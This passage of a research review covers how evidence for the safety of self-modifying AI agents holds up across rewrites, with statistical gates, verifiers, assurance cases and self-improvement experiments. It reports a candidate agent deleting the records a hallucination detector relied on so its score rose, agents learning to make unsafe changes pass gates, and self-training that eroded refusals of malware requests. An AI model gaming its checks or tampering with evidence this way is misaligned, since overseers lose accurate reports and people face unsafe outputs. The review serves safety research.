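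Removing a bad change can also be harder than detecting it. If the third of ten changes is bad and the next seven build on it, the company may have to discard all eight. An unsafe eviction routine can also serve wrong prices until the review at the end of the stage. A shorter stage limits how long this can last but doesn't prevent it.

Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be adequate for a short series of roughly 100 changes or fewer, if the risk budget is generous. But a developer who wants to keep an agent running for years can't treat each stage as a separate short series unless the reviews actually reset the risk.

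### More evidence for later changes

A stricter gate doesn't have to reject more good changes if it collects more data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. The gate compares each candidate with the current version on new data, and accepts it only if the test meets a required error rate. For the kth attempt, one such rate is

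α_k = δ / (k × (k + 1))

These rates add up to at most δ, which here is the permitted chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the chosen score. With δ = 5%, the rate is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second, and 0.002% for the 49th. The attempts don't have to be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

The extra evidence needed is manageable at first. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the operator wants an 80% chance of accepting a true improvement of 0.05. According to a formula in the paper, about 8,100 paired comparisons are enough for the first attempt and 16,600 for the 49th. The requirement grows with the logarithm of 1/α_k, where α_k is the error rate permitted on attempt k, so it roughly doubles over 49 attempts even though α_k falls more than a thousandfold.

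If the amount of evidence per attempt stays fixed, a real improvement becomes less likely to be accepted in later attempts. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations per test, Wu and colleagues calculate that the chance of accepting a real improvement of 0.10 drops from 29% at an error rate of 5% to under 5% at the lower error rate used for the tenth attempt. They also prove that if the strength of the evidence in each attempt has a fixed upper limit, the gate will accept only finitely many changes, which is similar to Scrivens's result. Increasing the evidence over successive attempts offers a way around this limit, but restarting the budget doesn't, because it loses the original lifetime guarantee.

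In 2,000 simulated runs on a small numerical task, a quick test on eight examples accepted at least one non-improving change in 76.5% of runs. The method with the shrinking budget accepted none but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A gate that used the same 5% error rate for every attempt also accepted none, and it needed fewer comparisons than the shrinking budget, so this experiment supports careful testing more than the shrinking budget.

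### Accepting only nearby changes

Scrivens's alternative to a classifier is a verifier that accepts only changes within a proved safe distance of a version that people have already checked. The distance is

r = m / L

The margin m is how far the checked version is from breaking the safety requirement. The Lipschitz constant L is an upper limit on how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. A parameter change smaller than r = m/L therefore moves the behaviour by less than m, which is too little to break the requirement.

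Suppose the cache agent has a threshold of 40 minutes and a hit rate of 85%, and the database needs a hit rate of at least 70%, which leaves a margin of 15 percentage points. If engineers can prove that moving the threshold by one minute changes the hit rate by at most 1.5 points, the safe distance is 10 minutes. The verifier then accepts any threshold between 30 and 50 minutes without a new test. If the proof is correct and the traffic stays within the operating domain, the verifier's false-acceptance rate is zero, so risk does not accumulate over repeated changes.

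The verifier accepts or rejects changes, as a classifier does, although Scrivens presents it as an escape from a limit on classification. It succeeds because it accepts some safe changes and no unsafe ones, which would be impossible under the overlap assumption. A classifier could do the same by using distance from the checked version as its feature. The useful distinction is therefore whether a gate has information that separates at least some safe changes from all unsafe ones.

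The comparison between the two kinds of gate also overstates the verifier's advantage. Over a million changes with a separation of 1 and a total risk budget of 1, Scrivens calculates that a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half. In the vehicle experiment, however, the verifier reached that acceptance rate only for changes about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers faced, so 500,000 of these may achieve less than 87 of the larger ones. At the larger size, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million.

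An agent can travel further if someone repeats the full check near the edge of the safe distance and starts again from there. In the companion preprint, Scrivens did this ten times for a simulated robot arm, and the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61, which allowed longer steps. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 because the best-performing movements passed close to them. In one of the five runs with obstacles, 6 of 400 checks accepted an unsafe change. A valid proof would have allowed none, so at least one of the numbers used to calculate the safe distance must have been wrong.

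### What the language-model tests checked

Scrivens also applied the verifier to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The changes affected only 147,456 added weights. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value of 16.3 after fine-tuning. This left a margin of about 16.3.

Scrivens estimated L, the upper bound on how fast the model changes with distance, as 0.168 by probing random directions and applying a fivefold safety factor. Dividing the margin by L would have allowed changes up to a distance of about 97, but Scrivens capped the distance at 2.53. All 50 random changes within that cap were safe, while 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe. The verifier accepted an estimated 35% of safe changes. The guarantee that it never accepts an unsafe change depends on the estimate of L, because the model might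 change faster in an unprobed direction.

Scrivens claims an unconditional guarantee only for small control networks with up to 17,408 parameters, where the constant L comes from a mathematical bound. For the largest of these networks, using this proved constant instead of an estimated one shrinks the safe distance from 0.024 to 0.00003. A similar bound for GPT-2 allows about three and a half training steps before the next full check. Scrivens considers it an open problem to calculate a proved constant that is practical for large language models.

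Even an unconditional guarantee about perplexity would not cover compliance with dangerous instructions, because a model could become much more likely to help an attacker while its perplexity stayed well below the limit.

A larger test, on the 7.6-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used hostile prompts instead. Scrivens first ran 200 training steps with a 10-prompt check. The verifier ran the check only 42 times, and the model passed every time. In a second run, Scrivens used 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, and the model failed 20 of 49 checks. The final model scored 0.98, below the 1.0 required for safety. A model within a valid distance of an approved version should have passed, so either the distance was too large or training had continued from a rejected version.

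### Limiting what the agent can become

A gate can also restrict the whole set of systems an agent could become. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (October 2025), Wang, Dorchen and Jin study when such an agent can still learn reliably from limited data.

Suppose the cache agent learns a rule for predicting, from traffic logs, whether anyone will request a page again within the hour. With only one threshold to adjust, the rule can't fit many coincidences in the log. If the agent is allowed to keep adding conditions, it can eventually write a rule that encodes last month's requests and is useless for predicting next month's.

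In learning theory, the VC dimension of a family of rules measures this flexibility, or capacity. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which the family contains a rule to match every possible labelling. Threshold rules of the form "yes if someone used the page recently enough" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single page either way, but no such rule can answer "no" for the more recently used of two pages and "yes" for the other.

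Wang and colleagues group all the rules an agent could reach through its own changes into one family. They prove that a general learning guarantee exists if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Under this guarantee, some fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to get close to the best rule in the family with high probability, whatever the traffic looks like.

Limiting each version separately isn't enough. A single fixed program has a VC dimension of 0 because it labels every example in only one way. But if the agent can replace it with any other program, the family of programs it can choose from can fit any log. Without a limit on that family, no amount of data guarantees that the agent will succeed on every kind of traffic. It may still do well on the traffic it actually gets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than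 worst-case theory predicts.

Their proposed safeguard, the two-gate rule, accepts a change only if it passes both of these tests:

- Its error on separate validation data is lower than the current version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- Its rules belong to a family whose VC dimension is at most K, which people fixed before seeing the validation data.

ε allows for sampling error in each measurement, and τ is the smallest true improvement the operator will accept. Suppose the current rule has a measured error of 10%, ε is 1 percentage point and τ is half a point. A new rule must then have a measured error of 7.5% or lower. Its true error is at most 8.5% and the old rule's is at least 9%, so the change lowers the true error by at least half a point.

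The chance that this reasoning fails does not grow with the number of accepted changes, because the allowance ε is large enough to cover every rule in the family at once. Covering the whole family takes more validation data, but the operator collects it only once and can reuse the same set for every change. Requiring a minimum gain also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the best rule in the family has 5%, an agent that must gain half a percentage point each time can make at most 30 accepted changes.

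The amount of validation data required can be large. Limiting the program's length would be one way to cap K. There are fewer than 2^8001 programs of up to 1,000 bytes, so their VC dimension is at most 8,000. If the unspecified constant in Wang and colleagues' formula is 1, an ε of one percentage point requires about 80 million validation examples. A language model with billions of adjustable weights could require far more.

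The two-gate rule controls average error, at best a proxy for safety. A new rule might make fewer mistakes overall but concentrate them on the payment page. Wang and colleagues also require that the gate stay fixed, or that any change to it preserve the same limit on capacity.

### When the agent changes the odds

At 5,000 requests a second, the web service handles 80 million requests in under five hours. Those requests would make a poor validation set, because requests from a single evening are neither independent nor typical of the month. Wang and colleagues assume that examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change, and state that changing or self-selected data would need different mathematics.

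A self-modifying agent can cause such changes itself. A new eviction routine changes which pages load quickly. This affects what visitors click on, and those clicks become the data for the next routine. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes agents that also produce their own evaluators, components and range of possible changes. The usual theorems require all of these to be fixed from outside.

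This removes the reason for relying on the theorems' conclusions, though they could still be true. Sengupta cites a result that repeated retraining stabilizes despite feedback if each update shifts the data only slightly and the measure of error is smooth enough. Sengupta's design therefore freezes the language model and allows changes only to a small adapter and the harness around the model, which makes the size of each change easier to measure. Whether the cited guarantees hold in the full loop remains, in Sengupta's words, an "open conjecture".

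The proposals can shift too. Take the gate with a false-acceptance rate of 0.01% and a separation of 1, and suppose the agent learns from past verdicts to make its unsafe changes score as well as safe ones. If the gate keeps the same threshold, its false-acceptance rate rises to 0.3%. Over 1,000 independent unsafe proposals, the chance of at least one false acceptance rises from about 10% to 96%. The risks still add up across proposals, but an operator who kept using the 0.01% rate would underestimate the total.

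Scrivens extends the classifier theorem to shifting distributions, but only if the error rates fall faster than the original theorem requires. In one place, Scrivens claims that the extension covers every schedule with a finite total, which contradicts the exception for slowly falling rates. Scrivens also says the finite ceiling does not assume that conditions stay the same, yet its formula contains a single fixed separation. The formula still gives an upper limit if the operator uses the largest separation that ever occurs.

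The 63% figure in the opening example also assumes that the gate's errors are independent. If the gate has one blind spot and the agent submits 1,000 versions of the same flaw, the chance that any of them passes may be much lower than 63%, but if one passes, hundreds might. Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Scrivens's model accounts for this because it evaluates the whole system after each change, but a gate that checks only the edited lines can miss it.

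All these calculations also need a definition of "unsafe". A simulated vehicle either hits an obstacle or doesn't, and a hit rate is either above 70% or below it. For a language model, Scrivens had to use perplexity or a list of prompts, and adding 40 prompts changed the verdict.

The verifier also needs a meaningful measure of distance between versions, which exists for weights and numerical settings but not for program text. Replacing "less than" with "greater than" changes one symbol but could make an eviction routine discard the most popular pages first. An operator could therefore use a proved safe distance at Tan's self-tuning grade, where the agent only adjusts numbers, but not for an agent that rewrites its code, prompts or tools.

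## How much test and operating evidence survives a change

When an agent rewrites code, most of the evidence for each new version comes from tests and past operation, and much of that evidence comes from code that is no longer in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose the cache agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure. If tasks are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. That chance is 5% when np is about 3. With a failure rate above 3/n, the agent would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This "rule of three" gives a bound of 0.1% for 3,000 clean tasks.

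Now suppose the agent rewrites itself every 500 tasks. The current version has completed at most 500, which supports only a failure rate below 0.6%, and just after a rewrite it has no record at all. The 3,000 tasks support a rate below 0.1% only as an average over the last six versions. That average would be 0.1% if the first five versions never failed and the current one failed 0.6% of the time, and the company runs only the current one. To support the 0.1% limit for every version, each would have to complete 3,000 tasks without a failure before the next rewrite.

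Small samples can be even less informative when the result is a score that varies between runs. In an image-recognition test by Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose by an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs. But one lower confidence bound on the gain, which assumes little about how the scores vary, was about −80 points, so the runs could not rule out a large loss.

The rule also requires representative tests. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the test environment must reproduce the real one, that something must correctly judge each result, and that the system must not change as it accumulates data. An agent that keeps notes can violate the last condition without rewriting any code.

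Khlaaf objects to measuring software safety through random failures at all, because a bug has a definite cause, unlike the random failure of a worn part, and a failure rate doesn't help engineers find that cause. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) accept that a program's inputs may fully determine its failures, but they argue that it is uncertain which inputs will arrive and which of them cause failures. On this view, a failure rate depends on both the program and the inputs it receives, so it can change when those inputs do. It can help a company decide whether to release a version, but it gives little information about inputs too rare to appear in the tests.

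### Why testing alone is not enough

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support very high confidence. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Aircraft designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. According to Bishop and colleagues, a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches the average American driver.

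A web cache does not need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but it handles far more events. At 5,000 requests a second, a failure that affects one request in a billion would occur about every 56 hours.

Engineers normally supplement testing by examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if engineers are 95% confident a system has no faults, n hours of operation without failure make another 10n likely. They think engineers cannot feasibly understand machine-learning components well enough to gain that confidence, because the components' inner workings are opaque. They would therefore surround these components with simpler guards that engineers can understand. Code that an agent writes is easier to inspect than weights, but someone has to read each version, because an engineer's confidence in a version comes from having studied it.

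Even a proof counts as evidence only to the extent that people trust it. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a system with a "proved" accident probability of one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the proof is wrong, and the accident probability in that case is one in a hundred, the overall probability is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it due to the chance that the proof is wrong.

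### When an old record counts for a new version

Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. A small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, although it is hard to decide how much weight to give it.

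Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, which is the probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the tests. Assessors seldom have enough evidence to specify a complete prior. With the conservative method, they make only the few statements about the prior that they can defend, then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those statements would give.

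Suppose the company requires 95% confidence that the cache agent fails on at most one task in 1,000. Before testing a new version, its engineers are 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. If they ignore earlier versions, the new version must complete about 1,730 tasks without a failure.

A long clean record for version 1 can reduce this number if the company has reason to believe that version 2 is no worse. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, give a formula for the confidence c that results when the old record is so long that extending it would add nothing:

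c = φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

- φ is the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.
- ε is the failure rate the engineers hope for, here one in 10,000.
- p is the highest acceptable rate, here one in 1,000.
- n is the number of clean tasks that the new version has completed.

With φ = 90%, the company reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean tasks, roughly half as many as before. After 500, confidence is only 93.4%, so an agent that rewrites itself every 500 tasks would never meet the requirement. With no tests of the new version, c equals φ, so the old record, no matter how long it is, cannot give more confidence than the company has that the change did no harm.

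A shorter record contributes less evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) models a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

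The formula also requires the company to be 90% confident that version 2 is no worse than version 1, whatever version 1's true failure rate is. Suppose the company knows only that the agent's routines are as good as the engineers' in 90% of cases. The exceptions might be the cases where the engineers' routine was unusually good. A very long record without failures suggests that version 1's routine was unusually good, so further failure-free operation of version 1 can lower the company's confidence in version 2.

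Some changes do meet the stricter condition. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system, because the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed. A fixed check that blocks expired pages would be a similar addition to the cache. A bug fix can also qualify, but some fixes introduce new bugs, so the company would base φ on how often similar fixes have done so.

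A self-improving agent makes most of its changes to raise a score. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change meant to improve performance does not necessarily improve safety, so a higher score is no reason to apply the old version's safety record to the new one.

A component that makes fewer errors can still make the whole system less safe if the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose version 1 makes 100 serious errors in a million tasks and the monitor catches 95. Version 2 makes 20 in the same number of tasks, but the monitor catches only 10. Uncaught errors rise from five to ten.

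Confidence also falls over a series of changes. If the company is 99% confident that each of 49 changes was harmless, and its doubts are independent, it can be only 61% confident that all 49 were. Version 1's record therefore provides little support for version 50 without new tests.

### Failures, fixes and staged releases

After a failure, a company might fix the fault and restart its count of clean tasks from zero. This is less cautious than it seems, because it discards the failure along with the earlier successes. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing.

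With one failure in n tasks, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, instead of 3/n with none. If the cache agent fails at task 500, the company needs about 4,200 more clean tasks to support a rate of 0.1%, compared with 3,000 if it restarts the count. By this simple calculation, restarting is stricter only if the failure comes after about task 1,750. The company should at least keep a self-modifying agent's failures on record after a rewrite, since otherwise the agent could erase them by changing one line of its code.

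Old evidence can also support a smaller claim. Bishop and colleagues propose a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation for which the risk of an accident stays below a chosen limit. Each stretch of safe operation extends it. A company could first release a new eviction routine on one server and add others as the record of safe operation grows. The horizon is measured in total use across all servers, so a hundred servers reach it a hundred times sooner than one.

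This suits versions that run only briefly, because a version that will complete 500 tasks needs evidence for only those 500. The risk still accumulates across versions.

### A test suite that has guided the changes

Running the full test suite on every version removes the need to rely on old results. But if the suite was also used to help select the changes, it is no longer an independent check.

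Suppose the suite tests how well a rule predicts whether visitors will request each of 1,000 pages again within the hour. Suppose also that these requests are unpredictable, so any rule is right half the time on new traffic. The agent writes 101 rules that guess at random and sees each rule's total score. It reverses the answers of any rule that scores below 50%, then combines all 101 rules by majority vote. The combined rule scores about 60% on the suite but still 50% on new traffic. The agent never saw the correct answer for any page, but each total score contained a little information about the answers, and the vote added it up.

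Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a remedy. Developers may study one set of data freely, while a second set stays hidden. When they ask for a score, a program compares the results on both sets. If the results roughly agree, it returns the score from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one. If they differ, it returns the hidden set's score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The noise limits how much any single hidden example influences the answers, so developers cannot easily tune a rule to those examples.

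Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a stricter method for self-improving agents, called REUSE. The agent learns only which of its candidates, if any, the gate accepted. The test set can therefore influence later candidates only through the history of these decisions, and the gate limits its error over every possible history. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each comparison may have an error rate of

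δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the permitted chance of ever accepting a false improvement, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which the gate accepted a change. With α = 5% and eight candidates per round, δ is about 0.16% in round 1. In round 100, after three acceptances, δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The improvement needed for acceptance grows much more slowly. Suppose the test set has 2,000 tasks and the old and new versions get different results on 10% of them. According to Sun and colleagues' approximation, the smallest gain the gate can reliably detect is about 2.7 percentage points in round 1 and about 6 in round 100.

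In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, a language model spent 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies types of forest. They repeated this 30 times for each of several gates, which decide whether to accept a change, and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples. With a 2,000-example test set, up to 20.7% of the changes a gate accepted were not improvements. REUSE accepted no false improvements, and its final program gained 7.02 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 7.04 for the best rival.

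The false improvements therefore did little damage to the final accuracy. The experiment also does not show that adaptive reuse caused most of them. A gate that applied an ordinary significance test to each candidate, without correcting for reuse, accepted only four false improvements in about 190 changes. Most of the other gates' errors probably came from accepting small gains without a significance test. Sun and colleagues also measured accuracy, not safety, and left coding agents to future work.

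The 20.7% is a share of accepted changes, not a false-acceptance rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposed changes are harmful, and a gate accepts 1% of the harmful ones and 30% of the good ones. It then accepts nine harmful changes and 30 good ones, so its false-acceptance rate is 1%, but 23% of the changes it accepts are harmful. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes another gate for model updates, also reports the share among accepted changes. Its bound on real data covers only the collection of datasets the gate was tested on, so an operator could not apply it to a new task.

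REUSE would be inconvenient for the cache agent because coding agents normally read error messages from failed tests to learn what to fix. The company could give the agent one suite for debugging and keep another hidden. If the agent can read or edit the hidden suite, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Tracing one rewrite through an assurance case

An assurance case connects test results to a claim about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a claim as a statement about a property of the system or its environment, evidence as observations or measurements, and an argument as the reasoning for why the evidence and smaller claims support a larger claim.

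*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), developed at the University of York, provides templates for such cases. SACE starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. It splits this into one claim about operation inside the defined operating context and another about operation outside it. Inside the context, engineers identify hazardous scenarios, write a "safe operating concept" that would prevent or reduce the harm, and turn it into requirements for each level of the design. They then supply evidence that the system meets them. At certain points, they must also justify their confidence in this work, for instance by arguing that the list of hazards is complete.

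Suppose the company builds a case for the claim that the cache is sufficiently safe against showing outdated prices. The agent then adds a second, smaller store for popular products, with a new function that returns pages directly from it:

| Part of the case | Support for version 1 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have identified the hazards | A review of the design | Incomplete, because the two stores can hold different prices for one product |
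| The cache never serves an expired page | A proof that both functions that return pages check the expiry time | Insufficient, because a third function now returns pages |
| Expiry times are correct | A review of the fixed code that sets them | Still valid if the second store uses the same times |
| At most 0.1% of requests show an outdated price | 3,000 clean requests, sampled at random | Applies only to version 1 |
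| The monitor restores the old routine in time | Timed tests and a fixed limit on how fast pages leave the cache | Valid only if the limit also covers the second store |

The argument relied on the proof about the two original functions to cover every page the cache serves. Without that step, the main claim is unsupported, though it may still be true. Rerunning the old tests won't restore the support, because none of them checks whether the two stores agree. Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to show that any part of a system not derived from its requirements has no unacceptable impact. The agent added a second store that nobody required, so engineers now have to show this for that store.

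SACE's main claim covers the system's whole life, but its activities all take place before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues leave safety management during operation to other processes. A self-modifying workflow would need to repeat the SACE activities affected by each rewrite.

### Assurance cases that change during operation

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes connecting parts of a safety argument to data from the running system and writing rules for what to do when the data contradict an assumption. For example, if the argument assumes at most 5,000 requests a second and traffic exceeds that limit, a rule could mark every claim that depends on it as unsupported and alert an engineer.

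More recent work on autonomous systems also treats the safety case as something to maintain. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want the running system to log any violation that would invalidate it. They review methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car built for Europe. Such a detector could warn the company that its test traffic is no longer representative. But it would probably miss the second store, because the agent changed the program while the traffic stayed the same. The company also needs a rule requiring a review of the safety case whenever the code changes.

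*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2018) describes ENTRUST, a method that produces some of the new evidence automatically. Engineers write most of the assurance case in advance and leave gaps for results that depend on the current configuration. Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle whose sensors could slow down or fail. The software estimated how well each sensor was working and used a mathematical model to check which combinations of sensors and speed met the mission's requirements. It then switched to one that did and added the result of the check to the case.

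The same approach could work for a cache agent that changes only its threshold. Engineers would build a model of how the threshold and traffic affect the hit rate. The software would update the traffic figures, find the thresholds that keep the hit rate above 70%, and record the check before switching. The evidence would be only as good as the model, which does not include a second store, so ENTRUST could not produce evidence for one until engineers extended the model and the argument. ENTRUST's assurance covers changes that people foresaw, much as some regulators approve planned changes to medical devices in advance.

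### What expires at each depth of change

How much evidence a company can keep depends on what the agent changed and on what the evidence assumed:

| What changed | Evidence that can survive | Evidence that expires |
|---|---|---|
| A setting within an approved range | Proofs and tests that cover the whole range | Failure rates measured only at the old setting |
| Prompts or memory | Proofs about the surrounding code, limits enforced by access rights | Failure rates for every task that uses the prompt or memory |
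| A tool | Tests of tasks that the tool cannot affect | Hazard analysis that assumed a fixed list of tools |
| Workflow structure | Tests of individual steps whose inputs stay the same | Failure rates for the whole workflow |
| Code | Proofs about unchanged parts whose assumptions still hold | Proofs about the changed code, and test results that depend on it |
| Model weights | Limits that hold whatever the model does | Failure rates for every task that uses the model, including monitoring |
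| The update procedure or gate | Evidence about the version now running | The gate's false-acceptance rate, and predictions about later versions |

The company can reuse part of an expired test and operating record if it has a specific reason to believe the changed system is no worse than before. It might have such a reason when the agent adds an independent check, but rarely when the agent retrains the model for a higher score. The depth of a change alone doesn't determine how much evidence survives, since a one-line prompt change can affect every task and a long rewrite of an isolated routine may affect only one.

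A change to the gate is easy to overlook because the service behaves exactly as before and a dashboard would show nothing unusual. All the tests of the running version still apply. However, the earlier evidence about how the gate would handle the next change no longer applies, so the company has to test the new gate before letting it accept any changes.

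## Experiments on agents that modify themselves

Several research groups have let agents rewrite their own code, memory, tools or weights, then compared the modified agents with the originals. Most groups measured only whether the agents got better at their tasks. Those that also measured safety mostly found that it declined.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a programming test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent reads the logs from its own tests, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes it into its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds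 it to an archive. The system then picks agents from the archive to modify again. It favours those that score well and have few descendants, but any agent can be picked.

The agents could change their prompts, tools and workflow. The language model's weights, the benchmark tasks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, producing one agent in each, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the changes. On SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems from open-source Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

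The Polyglot result also illustrates how reusing a small test can inflate scores. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The 50 tasks do not seem to have been unusually easy, since the original agent scored about 14% on both. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, and picking the best of many agents on the same tasks tends to select one that was partly lucky.

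Two control experiments tested which parts of the system mattered, and the full system outperformed both. In one, the original agent, rather than its improved versions, wrote every change. Performance improved early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, so a bad change made later improvements harder.

Some of the improvements also carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot showed only a small gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%.

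Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, though noise may explain one or both drops. A gate that required a measured improvement from every change would have rejected both ancestors, and the system might then never have reached its best agent.

Every agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with strict time limits and restricted network access. Zhang and colleagues monitored the code changes and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. But their benchmarks measure coding ability, so the scores don't measure whether the best agent would refuse a dangerous request as often as the original agent.

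### An agent that removed the evidence

The researchers also used the system to try to make an agent hallucinate less when using its tools. According to Pu and colleagues, a hidden detector checked for hallucination using records that the agent's own code produced. One candidate agent removed that code, so the detector had nothing to penalise and the score went up, although the hallucination remained.

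The agent's change scope excluded the detector but included the evidence the detector depended on. The same problem arises when a cache eviction routine reports its own hit rate. A sandbox does not help, because the agent never had to leave it. The record of changes did help, because it let people see how the agent had gained its score.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Pu et al., 2026) looks for similar edits in every part of the process that runs, scores, selects and records agents. Such audits depend on complete records, and an auditor can misjudge what an edit was for.

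### Later systems

Other researchers published a similar system, SICA, at about the same time. Pu and colleagues report that its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% as it edited itself 15 times, which cost about $7,000 in model fees. The experiment had no control in which the same unmodified agent wrote every change, so it can't show whether the gain came from better self-modification or from a longer search.

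Later experiments let systems change more of themselves and use better experimental controls. In Hyperagents (2026), a "meta-agent" may rewrite both the agent that does the task and its own procedure for improving that agent. Its developers ran it for up to 100 search iterations in areas such as paper review and robotics, compared it with a fixed meta-agent, and reused the revised meta-agent in new domains. Evo² (2026) trains the model that proposes changes to a harness and compares it with an untrained model, keeping the search procedure and the task agent the same. Pu and colleagues observe that such studies mostly measure capability and seldom check at the same time whether the system still obeys its constraints.

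Some of the reported gains may also come from extra feedback or computing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), which Pu and colleagues cite, found that the advantage of evolving agent programs over a plain search can disappear when both get the same feedback and computing budget.

### Safety after changes to the weights

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety before and after self-modification, and tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow separately. They use "misevolution" to mean self-modification that leads to unintended harmful results.

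To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues first examined Absolute-Zero, a method in which a language model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. They compared four released models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, with their versions before self-training. The share of safe responses to 400 harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. They also gave the two models that specialised in code 160 requests for malicious software. After self-training, the refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in the smaller model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the larger one. In a separate run of 200 training steps, tests after every ten steps showed a gradual decline in safety.

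The decline happened even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. It may not be specific to self-modification, because Pu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also made two models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The operator has a less safe agent either way, but to isolate the effect of a model choosing its own data, researchers would have to train a second copy on the same amount of data from people.

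SEAgent is a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a computer through its screen. It trains on tasks that get harder as it improves and focus on its recent failures. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 of the 492 tasks in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. It completed unsafe actions at a rate of 39.5% before training and 55.3% after. The trained model followed some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked links to phishing sites it had previously avoided.

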